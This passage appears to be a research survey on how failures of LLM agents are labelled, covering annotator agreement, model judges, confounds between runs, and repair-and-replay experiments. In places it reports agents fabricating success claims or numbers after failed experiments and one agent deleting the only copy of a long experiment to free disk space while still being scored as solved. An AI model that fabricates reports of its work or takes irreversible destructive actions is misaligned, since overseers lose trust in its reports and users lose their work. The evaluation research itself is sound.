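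In the study behind ARFT, the taxonomy of 45 failure patterns, Fei and colleagues had three experts label 50 runs drawn from all eight systems. Kappa reached 0.85 in the last of five rounds. The experts agreed more easily when a file contradicted the report than when they had to judge the agent's reasoning, so the researchers treat their counts for the cognitive depth group as less reliable. That group includes the most common pattern, finding a severe flaw and leaving it uncorrected. The researchers give no separate kappa for the group.

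*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the MAST list of 14 failure types, based on teams of agents that write software, solve mathematics problems and use apps. Three annotators labelled five runs and reached a kappa of 0.24. After rewriting the definitions, they reached 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five. The paper gives a headline kappa of 0.88 for 15 runs. However, 0.88 is exactly the mean of the last two rounds, and the mean of all three is 0.67, so the figure most likely describes the ten runs in those last two rounds. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the list.

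Barke and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on 30 runs from customer service, cloud incidents, and web and file tasks. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. The cloud-incident runs in their collection have a median length of three steps, so annotators had few places to disagree about where those runs went wrong, though each step contains several smaller ones.

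Agreement was lower in HORIZON, a study of how agents fail as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, had two experts label 40 failed runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks using seven categories, and kappa was 0.61. Some categories are hard to tell apart when reading a log. "Catastrophic forgetting" means the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context, while "memory limitation" means the instruction had dropped out. To choose between them, a reader has to know what was still in the model's context at that moment.

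### Agreeing on where, but not on what

The most detailed figures on agreement are in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators read each failed run and chose the critical step. They also recorded the phase in which the error arose (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and categorized the error by what it contradicted, such as the task instructions or something the agent had already seen.

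| Label | Customer service, 400 runs | Long coding tasks, 86 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Phase | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Category | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The coding runs averaged about 120 steps, four times as many as the customer service runs, and annotators agreed much less on the step and the phase. An annotator who chose a different step might well have given it a different phase and category, so some of the disagreement could carry over from one label to the next. That can't be the main reason for disagreement in the customer service runs, where annotators nearly always chose the same step but still often disagreed about its category.

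These figures give reason for caution about ranking the stages of research. When people labelled the phases of an agent's reasoning on long runs, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.42. A phase of reasoning isn't the same as a stage of research, but labelling either takes a similar judgement. The research agents in Fei and colleagues' study had runs nearly as long, at 92 steps on average.

An earlier exercise by the same team suggests why the critical step is hard to agree on. Three computer science students marked every step that contained an error in 50 failed runs, with a kappa of 0.54. They then classified each error other than the critical one as repaired by the agent, persisting to the end, or remaining but harmless, and kappa fell to 0.38. The critical-step rule requires a similar judgment, because an annotator has to decide whether the agent recovered.

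Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) found similar difficulty with runs written to illustrate particular failures. Their benchmark, *ATBench*, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. For each of its 1,000 synthetic runs, a program chose a source of risk, a failure mode and a type of harm, and language models then wrote a run to match. Reviewers later corrected the labels, including 67 failure-mode labels. Three graduate students with the full definitions then labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. On average, they matched the final label 84.7% of the time for the source of risk and for the harm, but only 67.3% for the failure mode.

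These percentages are raw matches with the final label, so they are not comparable with the kappas above. If all 14 failure modes were equally common, 67.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65. The kappa would be lower if a few modes were much more common than the rest. The students disagreed with the label about a third of the time, even though most of the runs had been created to show the failure it names. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to categories that are close in meaning.

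Agreement was also high in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined coding agents that work through a command line, but the procedure was very different. Two people labelled each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, and their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label.

| Study | Type of agent | Runs compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
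| Fei and colleagues, ARFT | Research agents | 50 | 0.85 |
| Cemri and colleagues, MAST | Other: teams of agents | 5 per round | 0.24, then 0.92 and 0.84 |
| Barke and colleagues | Other: customer service, cloud incidents, web and files | 30 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues, HORIZON | Other: web, operating systems, databases, robots | 40 | 0.61 |
| Qi and colleagues | Other: customer service | 400 | 0.41 to 0.91 |
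| Qi and colleagues | Other: coding | 86 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Other: command-line coding | 1,184 | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues | Other: synthetic safety runs | 50 | 67.3% raw match on failure mode |

### Refining definitions on the runs that are scored

When annotators disagree about a run, they usually discuss it and rewrite the definition that caused the disagreement. If they then label the same run again, agreement will rise because they wrote the new definition to settle that case, even if it is no clearer for other runs.

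This may have happened with ARFT. Fei and colleagues describe one sample of 50 runs and five rounds of labelling and revision, and they don't mention new runs for the later rounds. If the experts reused the sample, 0.85 reflects the consensus they reached about those runs, and agreement on new ones could be lower. Cemri and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing five new runs for each round, so that they would not test the definitions on the runs used to write them. Their rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.92 is too large to dismiss, although with five runs a round, some of it could come from an easier set.

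Annotators can keep some advantages even when they label new runs. The MAST annotators spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, which probably gave them a shared understanding that the written definitions don't fully capture. The ARFT experts and the annotators in Barke et al. had also helped develop the categories they used. These three teams report the highest agreement on categories among the studies in which no model drafted the labels. A developer who uses one of these lists without the same preparation would probably agree with the original annotators less often than they agreed with each other.

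Different teams can also mean different things by the same label. Barke and colleagues relabelled some runs from Who&When, an earlier dataset of failures by teams of agents. In one run, the original annotators had marked a failure that the agents later got around by switching from a web browser to a file reader. Barke and colleagues instead marked a later step, where an agent made up a file path. The two teams could disagree in this way even if the annotators within each team agreed perfectly.

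### Leaving out disputed runs

Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs. In 24 of them, no two annotators chose the same critical step, so the researchers dropped those runs and calculated agreement on the other 86. Dropping them is reasonable for building a benchmark, which needs an answer for every run, but it leaves the clearest disagreements out of the agreement calculation.

On the 86 runs kept, pairs of annotators chose the same step 66.7% of the time. No pair agreed on any of the 24 dropped runs, so a rough estimate for all 110 is 66.7% × 86 ÷ 110, or about 52%. Chance agreement on one step out of more than a hundred is close to zero, so kappa would also be about 0.52, compared with the published 0.67. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well three people would agree on a new set of long runs.

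### Starting from a model's draft

Some teams save time by giving annotators a model's draft to correct, as with the stage labels in FIRE-Bench. This can make the work more accurate, because a good draft points to evidence that a tired reader would miss. But the annotators' answers are then no longer fully independent, because they have all seen the same draft.

When two reviewers correct the same draft labels, less careful reviewing can make them agree more often while leaving more labels wrong. Suppose the draft is wrong in 20% of runs and each reviewer independently catches half of the errors. Suppose also that they never change a correct label, and always agree on the correction when they both catch an error. They will agree on 90% of runs, including the 5% of runs where both kept a wrong label. If each catches only one error in ten, they will agree on about 96% of runs, including the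 16% of runs where both kept a wrong label.

The high kappas in Zhao and colleagues' study could therefore come from clear definitions and careful checking, or from reviewers accepting the draft. The researchers knew that models often misjudge code, and they had both reviewers go through the complete run and verify the evidence, which should have caught many errors. They could have measured the draft's influence by having people label some runs without it and comparing the results.

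Qi and colleagues gave annotators drafts from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared each draft with the final labels to check for undue influence. On the coding runs, the draft's critical step matched the final one in 55.8% of cases for GPT-5.4, 31.4% for Gemini and 48.8% for Claude, so the annotators didn't simply copy one model.

Even so, the models' three suggestions reduced a choice among 120 steps to a choice among a few, so finding a majority for most runs is weak evidence that the label is clear. If the models had always named three different steps and each annotator had picked one of them at random, at least two annotators would have chosen the same step in 78% of runs, the same share that the researchers kept (86 of 110). The annotators were clearly not guessing, since the published figures imply that all three chose the same step in about 39% of the 110 runs,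 compared with 11% for random picking.

### Pooling common and rare failures

Pooling many yes-or-no categories into one kappa can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose annotators mark one failure in 90% of runs and another in 10%. If two people mark them at random at those rates, they will agree 82% of the time on each failure. That is the agreement expected by chance, so each failure has a kappa of zero. When the two failures are pooled, however, half of all the answers are "yes", so chance agreement is calculated as 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The pooled kappa is higher only because both annotators mark the first failure more often than the second, which they could do without reading the runs.

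This could matter for ARFT, whose patterns each appear in from one to 660 of the 800 runs. Fei and colleagues publish only aggregate agreement, so readers cannot tell how much of it reflects differences between runs. A kappa for each pattern would avoid the problem, though rare patterns would need a larger sample than 50 runs.

### Model judges compared with people

Some of these studies had people label only a sample of the runs and relied on a model judge for the rest. Fei and colleagues compared two such judges with their experts on the same 50 runs. Both judges were Claude Opus 5. The one used in the full study could open each run's files, while the other read only the transcript, in a single call.

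| Measure | Transcript only | Transcript and files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes-or-no answers that matched the experts | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Share of the judge's labels that the experts also gave | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Share of the experts' labels that the judge found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa for the 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Kappa for the four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Access to files very likely accounts for much of the improvement, but the better judge also had a detailed rubric and many more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access.

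If the experts were right, a match of 92.1% means that between three and four of the 45 answers for each run are wrong on average. Errors at that rate would hardly affect a pattern that appears in most runs, but they could easily distort a rare one. Opus 4.8 had hallucinated results in three of its 100 runs, so two or three mistaken labels would change that figure substantially. Labeling errors are much less likely to explain the gap between Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max, which had 3 and 36 such runs.

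The judge may also have been stricter in the test than in the full study. If the percentages in the table pool all the yes-or-no answers, they imply about 10 labels per run on the 50 test runs, compared with an average of 16 on all 800 runs. The difference could come from a different way of averaging the test results. But if the judge did label more freely in the full study, the published agreement doesn't fully apply to that study's counts.

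Cemri and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 as a judge of MAST's failure types. When o1 was given only the definitions, its kappa against the human labels was 0.58. Adding examples of each failure raised kappa to 0.77 and the share of matching answers from 89% to 94%. The test used the labels from their third round, which covered only five runs. The judge then labeled most of the rest of their collection of more than 200 runs.

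Model judges do much worse when they have to find the exact step where a long run went wrong. Qi and colleagues gave seven models the failed coding runs and asked them to identify the critical step. The models matched the human label in 7% to 17% of cases. The researchers' own method, which tracks whether each error was later repaired, reached 24%. On the shorter customer service runs, the seven models scored between 41.5% and 52.5%. A good kappa for broad patterns is therefore little evidence that a judge can find the critical step.

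Naming a failure mode from a fixed list can be just as hard. On *ATBench*, the best model chose the right failure mode in 16.5% of unsafe runs, compared with 67.3% for people on the sample they labelled. These results are for models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

### Why a judge can match people and still be wrong

In HORIZON, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, while a model judge agreed with one of them at 0.84 on 40 runs. A judge that matches one person this closely must also share that person's label in many of the cases where the two people disagreed, though Wang and colleagues present the result as strong validation.

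Suppose the two people disagreed on 12 of the 40 runs and the judge disagreed with the first person on 5. Those numbers would give the two published kappas if chance agreement were about 23%. The judge would then have disagreed with the second person on between 7 and 17 runs. If the researchers had compared the judge with the second person instead, the judge's kappa might have been no higher than the one between the two people.

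A judge can also learn a team's habits along with its definitions. The examples that improved o1's agreement on MAST illustrated each failure, but o1 may also have learned from them how the team settled borderline cases. The judge and the experts behind ARFT used the same rubric, so if it counts something as a failure that other researchers would not, both will label it a failure and kappa will rise.

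When human labels start as model drafts, annotators can adopt the model's errors. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, GPT-5.4's drafts matched 55.8% of the final critical steps when it had details of the failed tests. When it had only the run and the fact that the run had failed, it matched 10.5%. The extra information must have helped, but the annotators had also read the drafts written with test details before choosing their labels. If they accepted a wrong step from a draft, that step would still count as a match.

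People and models can also miss the same failure without influencing each other. If an agent accidentally tests its image classifier on training images, the log may contain nothing unusual. A person and a model who read only the log would then probably both label the run a success, and they could agree on many such runs while being wrong about all of them.

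## Whether a label names the cause of failure

Two people can agree on a label that doesn't explain why a run failed. Suppose both label a run "premature termination" because the agent quit after 20 minutes. The label is accurate, but the agent might have failed even with more time. When PaperBench removed the option to stop early, o1 wrote more code but got no better at running it.

A label is more likely to name the cause of failure if the error it describes is rarer in successful runs, if that difference holds among runs of the same task, and if correcting the error turns failures into successes. The last check gives the strongest evidence because it changes the run, while the other two only compare records. Most studies that use these checks are of agents that write software or answer questions, so their figures may not apply to machine learning research.

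### Errors in successful runs

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, labelled successful runs as well as failed ones. Deep-research agents search the web over many steps and combine the findings into an answer. Three models each attempted 465 questions in two scaffolds, for 2,790 runs. The researchers divided each run into spans, or stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a source. A span counted as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent corrected did not count.

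At least one error appeared in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. Since 1,890 runs contained an error, these percentages imply that about half of all runs failed, including about 73% of the runs with an error and about 4% of those without one. The association is strong, but roughly 500 runs succeeded despite an error, so finding an error in a failed run is not enough to show that the error caused the failure.

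The labelling may also exaggerate the link between errors and failure. Annotators could see the correct answer while they reviewed a run, so they could tell whether it had failed and may have searched failed runs harder for errors. Part of the link also follows from the definition, which counts an error only if it affects the answer.

Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with them failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as skipping a check or searching among the wrong candidates. A developer who looked only at the counts would probably fix the evidence gaps first and might gain less than expected.

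Wang and colleagues also calculated error rates for each stage of work. Only 2.9% of search spans were errors, compared with 60.5% of decisions and 51.8% of final answers. Dividing by the number of spans keeps searching from looking risky just because agents do so much of it. But the high rate for final answers may reflect little more than how often the answers were wrong. It is close to the share of runs that failed, and a span that delivers a wrong answer would nearly always count as an error.

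A taxonomy built only from failed runs can't show whether a behaviour is more common in failures than in successes. Kwa and colleagues labelled half of o1's 32 sampled failures as abandonment, which includes submitting an unchecked answer. Submitting unchecked answers would do little to explain the failures if o1 also did it in half of its successful runs, but it would be a much more likely cause if o1 did it in only 5% of them.

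Three other studies compare successful and failed runs, but they define errors differently. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs by teams of agents for local errors that did not seem to decide the outcome. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. The command-line study by Zhao and colleagues, which included 610 successful runs, recorded whether the agent received a visible error signal.

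| Study | What the researchers looked for | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, deep research | An error that affected the answer | 97.3% | 36.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, teams of agents | A local error that did not seem to decide the outcome | 75.2% | 54.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A first mistake (calculated from the published counts) | 57% | 30% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A visible error signal | 72% | 74% |

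Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, so a count of crashes would not have separated the two groups. However, 92% of successful runs reacted to at least one signal before the point where recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of that gap comes from the method, because failed runs often reached that point early and had less time to react.

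Rahman and colleagues found no decisive first mistake in about 43% of failed runs, and describe these failures as building up gradually. An annotator following the critical-step rule would still have to choose a step in each of these runs.

### Comparing runs of the same task

A difficult task can produce both an error and a failure without the error causing the failure. For example, earlier studies of coding agents found that failed runs tend to be longer. Difficult tasks may lead to both long runs and failures, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that agents fail because they wander or get stuck in loops.

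Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied how run length relates to failure, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 software repair tasks. When they compared each agent's successes with its own failures across all tasks, the failed runs tended to be longer. Nearly every agent attempted every task, so they could also compare different agents' runs of the same task. In that comparison, failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones.

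A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents make ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one.

| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 runs of 20 steps | 2 runs of 15 steps |
| Hard | 2 runs of 60 steps | 8 runs of 50 steps |
| Average over both tasks | 28 steps | 43 steps |

The failed runs are shorter than the successful ones on each task but longer on average across both tasks, because most failures come from the hard task, where every run takes longer. Timeout labels could mislead in the same way, since agents are more likely to hit a time limit on tasks they would have failed anyway.

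Comparing runs on the same task can't separate the effect of an agent's habits from the effect of its model, because the runs come from different agents. If stronger models also tend to work more thoroughly, a short run may only be a sign of a weaker model. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often when they tested more and read more of the code before editing, but that these habits depended more on the agent than on the task.

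Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at one task would avoid both problems. Kwa and colleagues' agents attempted each task about eight times, so their data would allow this comparison if someone also labelled the successful runs. The comparison would still leave out tasks that the agent never solved. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 55 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any agent, and developers may most want to understand these failures.

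Combining different kinds of task can also reverse a result. Rahman and colleagues asked whether agents that noticed their first mistake were more likely to recover. In software repair, 76% of agents recovered whether or not they had noticed. In terminal tasks, 18% recovered after noticing and 16% without noticing. When the researchers pooled the tasks, noticing a mistake appeared to make recovery less likely, because most of the agents that noticed were working on terminal tasks, where few recovered.

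The same problem affects their evidence that errors spread. In software repair, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. An early mistake probably does lead to later ones, but some of this difference would appear even if no error caused another, because weak agents and hard tasks also produce runs with many wrong steps.

### Repairing the labelled step

A more direct method is to return a failed run to the labelled step, correct that step and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging system that tests diagnoses this way. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a repair as successful if replacing a step and rerunning everything after it turns the failure into a success.

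One success after a repair is weak evidence that the labelled error caused the failure, because an agent may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. In their study of agent teams, Huang and colleagues therefore replayed each run both with the labelled error unchanged and with it corrected. They used 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and the agents continued from there. The table gives the share of failed runs that then succeeded, averaged over the errors in each run.

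| System and benchmark | Error unchanged | Error corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, general knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, general knowledge (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
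| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

In the school mathematics row, almost half of the failed runs succeeded after the correction, but most of those would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Without the unchanged replay, the correction would seem to have rescued every run that succeeded.

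Correcting the error clearly helped in the top four rows, even though the study covered only errors that had not seemed to decide the outcome. In these systems, reading the log was evidently an unreliable way to tell which errors mattered.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the labels marked the right steps. A correction written by another model can bring in knowledge that the agent lacked, and that help might have worked just as well at a step without an error. Testing this would require giving the same kind of help at randomly chosen steps. The gains also came from questions with short answers, and there was no clear gain on the two web benchmarks, which are closer to research work.

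In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a failure's label points to the right kind of fix. They finalized each failure's label before looking at how any remedy performed. They then matched each type of failure with a remedy: written instructions for failures to follow a procedure, a richer scaffold for execution failures, and a stronger model for failures of knowledge or reasoning. They compared the matching remedy with the others on the same failures.

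For execution failures, the richer scaffold raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points more than the other remedies did on average (95% interval 4.8 to 13.9). For procedural failures, written instructions beat the average of the other remedies by 3.8 points, but the interval, −5.7 to 14.5, includes zero, so the label did not clearly identify the right remedy. For failures of knowledge or reasoning, the stronger model led by 64.5 points, but it fixed the most runs whatever the label, so its lead is weak evidence that the label was informative. In 59.7% of the comparisons, no remedy worked by itself.

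A scaffold that returned error messages and allowed retries also worked best on failures that produced a visible signal. On questions that required a search through Wikipedia, it fixed 24.2% of one small model's failures that produced a signal and 1.5% of those that did not. It would probably fix few hallucinated results, because they rarely produce an error message.

Rahman and colleagues also used their labels to raise success rates, but without repairing any steps. They trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several complete runs. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of about seven of its 89 tasks. It rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of biological data analysis tasks. These gains show that Scout can identify better runs, but it could do that from the symptoms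 of failure alone, so they don't show that its labels name the causes.

Intervening can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, in runs that would otherwise have succeeded at once. Agents told to go back often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. A repair experiment therefore has to include successful runs to measure this harm. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, corrections lowered the share of MetaGPT's successful runs that stayed successful from 98.0% to 91.7%.

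### Whether a replay starts from the same place

A repair experiment also depends on restoring the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should change that event, continue the run and measure how closely an unedited replay matches the original. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

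The researchers also showed how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. The saved copies had the same contents as the original states but left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. As a result, the restored runs diverged from the original in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

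The restored runs matched one another in every state, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved the position, every restored run matched the original. The final grade never changed, so the fault may have little practical effect, but the researchers did not test it with a language model making the decisions.

Restoring a machine learning experiment would often be harder, because the saved state might have to include a partly trained model, the order of the training data and any jobs still running. Repeating the rest of the run several times could also take days of computing, which probably helps explain why researchers have mostly tested repairs on shorter tasks.

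### The first error and the first visible sign

Even when one error causes a run to fail, the failure often becomes visible much later. Zhao and colleagues therefore marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; the point of no return, when the run stopped being recoverable; and the first visible failure, the earliest outward sign that something had gone wrong.

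In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a folder managed by version control:

| Moment | Median step across failed runs | What happened in the website run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 | At step 2, a command to enter the folder failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked |
| Point of no return | About 12 | At step 6, the agent began building the site in the wrong place |
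| First visible failure | About 16 | At step 23, the version-control program reported that it was not in the right folder |

A reader labelling the first visible failure would probably blame a command near the end of the run, while one labelling the decisive error would blame an unchecked assumption at the start. A developer might respond to the first label by improving how the agent handles version control, and to the second by having the agent check its location.

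Across all the failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through and the visible sign of it more than halfway through. In a research project, an agent might mix up two columns while preparing the data and notice only during analysis that the results make no sense. Labelling the visible failure would count this as an analysis failure, even though the agent made the mistake during data preparation.

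The point of no return is harder to establish. Zhao and colleagues define it as the point after which the agent never recovered, though they say it might still have been able to. In the website run, the agent could presumably have moved its files into the right folder even after step 23. Restarting runs from the supposed point of no return would show how often an agent can still recover.

Counting every mistake instead of only the first also changes which category appears to cause the most failures. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. One bad assumption can lead to a dozen failed commands, so counting every mistake gives more weight to later errors.

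Hallucinated results may also follow from failure more often than they cause it. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no return. In *MLR-Bench*, too, agents often made up numbers after an experiment had failed. Stopping the fabrication would make those reports more accurate, but most of the runs would probably still fail.

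### Faults in the test

Some failures have little to do with the agent. A server may go down, the machine may lack a file the task needs, or the scorer may reject a correct answer. Labelling such a run as an agent error would hide the cause, and improving the agent might not prevent the failure.

Answer formats often cause trouble. In Jin and colleagues' study, one task asked questions about a short passage and required an exact match with the expected answer. Under the benchmark's own prompt, the smallest model often replied in a full sentence and scored about 11%, although 96.1% of its responses contained a correct answer. A long response can contain the right words by accident, so 96.1% may be too high, but most of these failures were clearly about format. The agent was at fault if the instructions asked for a short answer, and otherwise the fault was in the test.

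Studies differ in how they handle infrastructure failures, which affects their totals. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed runs before labelling if they had failed only because an outside service timed out. Barke and colleagues kept such runs and gave them their own category, system failure, which accounted for 14.3% of the critical steps in cloud-incident runs and 2.6% in customer service.

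Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs, nearly a quarter, because they ended abnormally or never finished. Incomplete runs are hard to label, and the researchers attribute most of these endings to the infrastructure. But agents can also cause them, as some did on MLE-bench by overloading their own machines. A rule that drops every abnormal ending would discard runs like those too. Low counts of timeouts or resource exhaustion could then be due more to the rule than to how the agents behaved.

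A test can also pass a run that it should have failed. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and still received credit for solving its task. Depending on which model judged the logs, 3 to 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible destructive action. Such cases distort comparisons between successful and failed runs by putting serious errors in the successful group.

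Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study required changes to no more than ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten, so an inability to find the code does not explain the failures. After reading the runs, the researchers attributed the failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of how the software fits together.

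That explanation is plausible, but these tasks also had about twice as many tests as similar tasks that every agent solved. Some of the tests could require behaviour that the task description leaves out. Running a known correct solution in the same environment would reveal a broken machine or scorer. To find out whether the tests reject other valid solutions, someone would have to compare the agents' rejected code with the task description.
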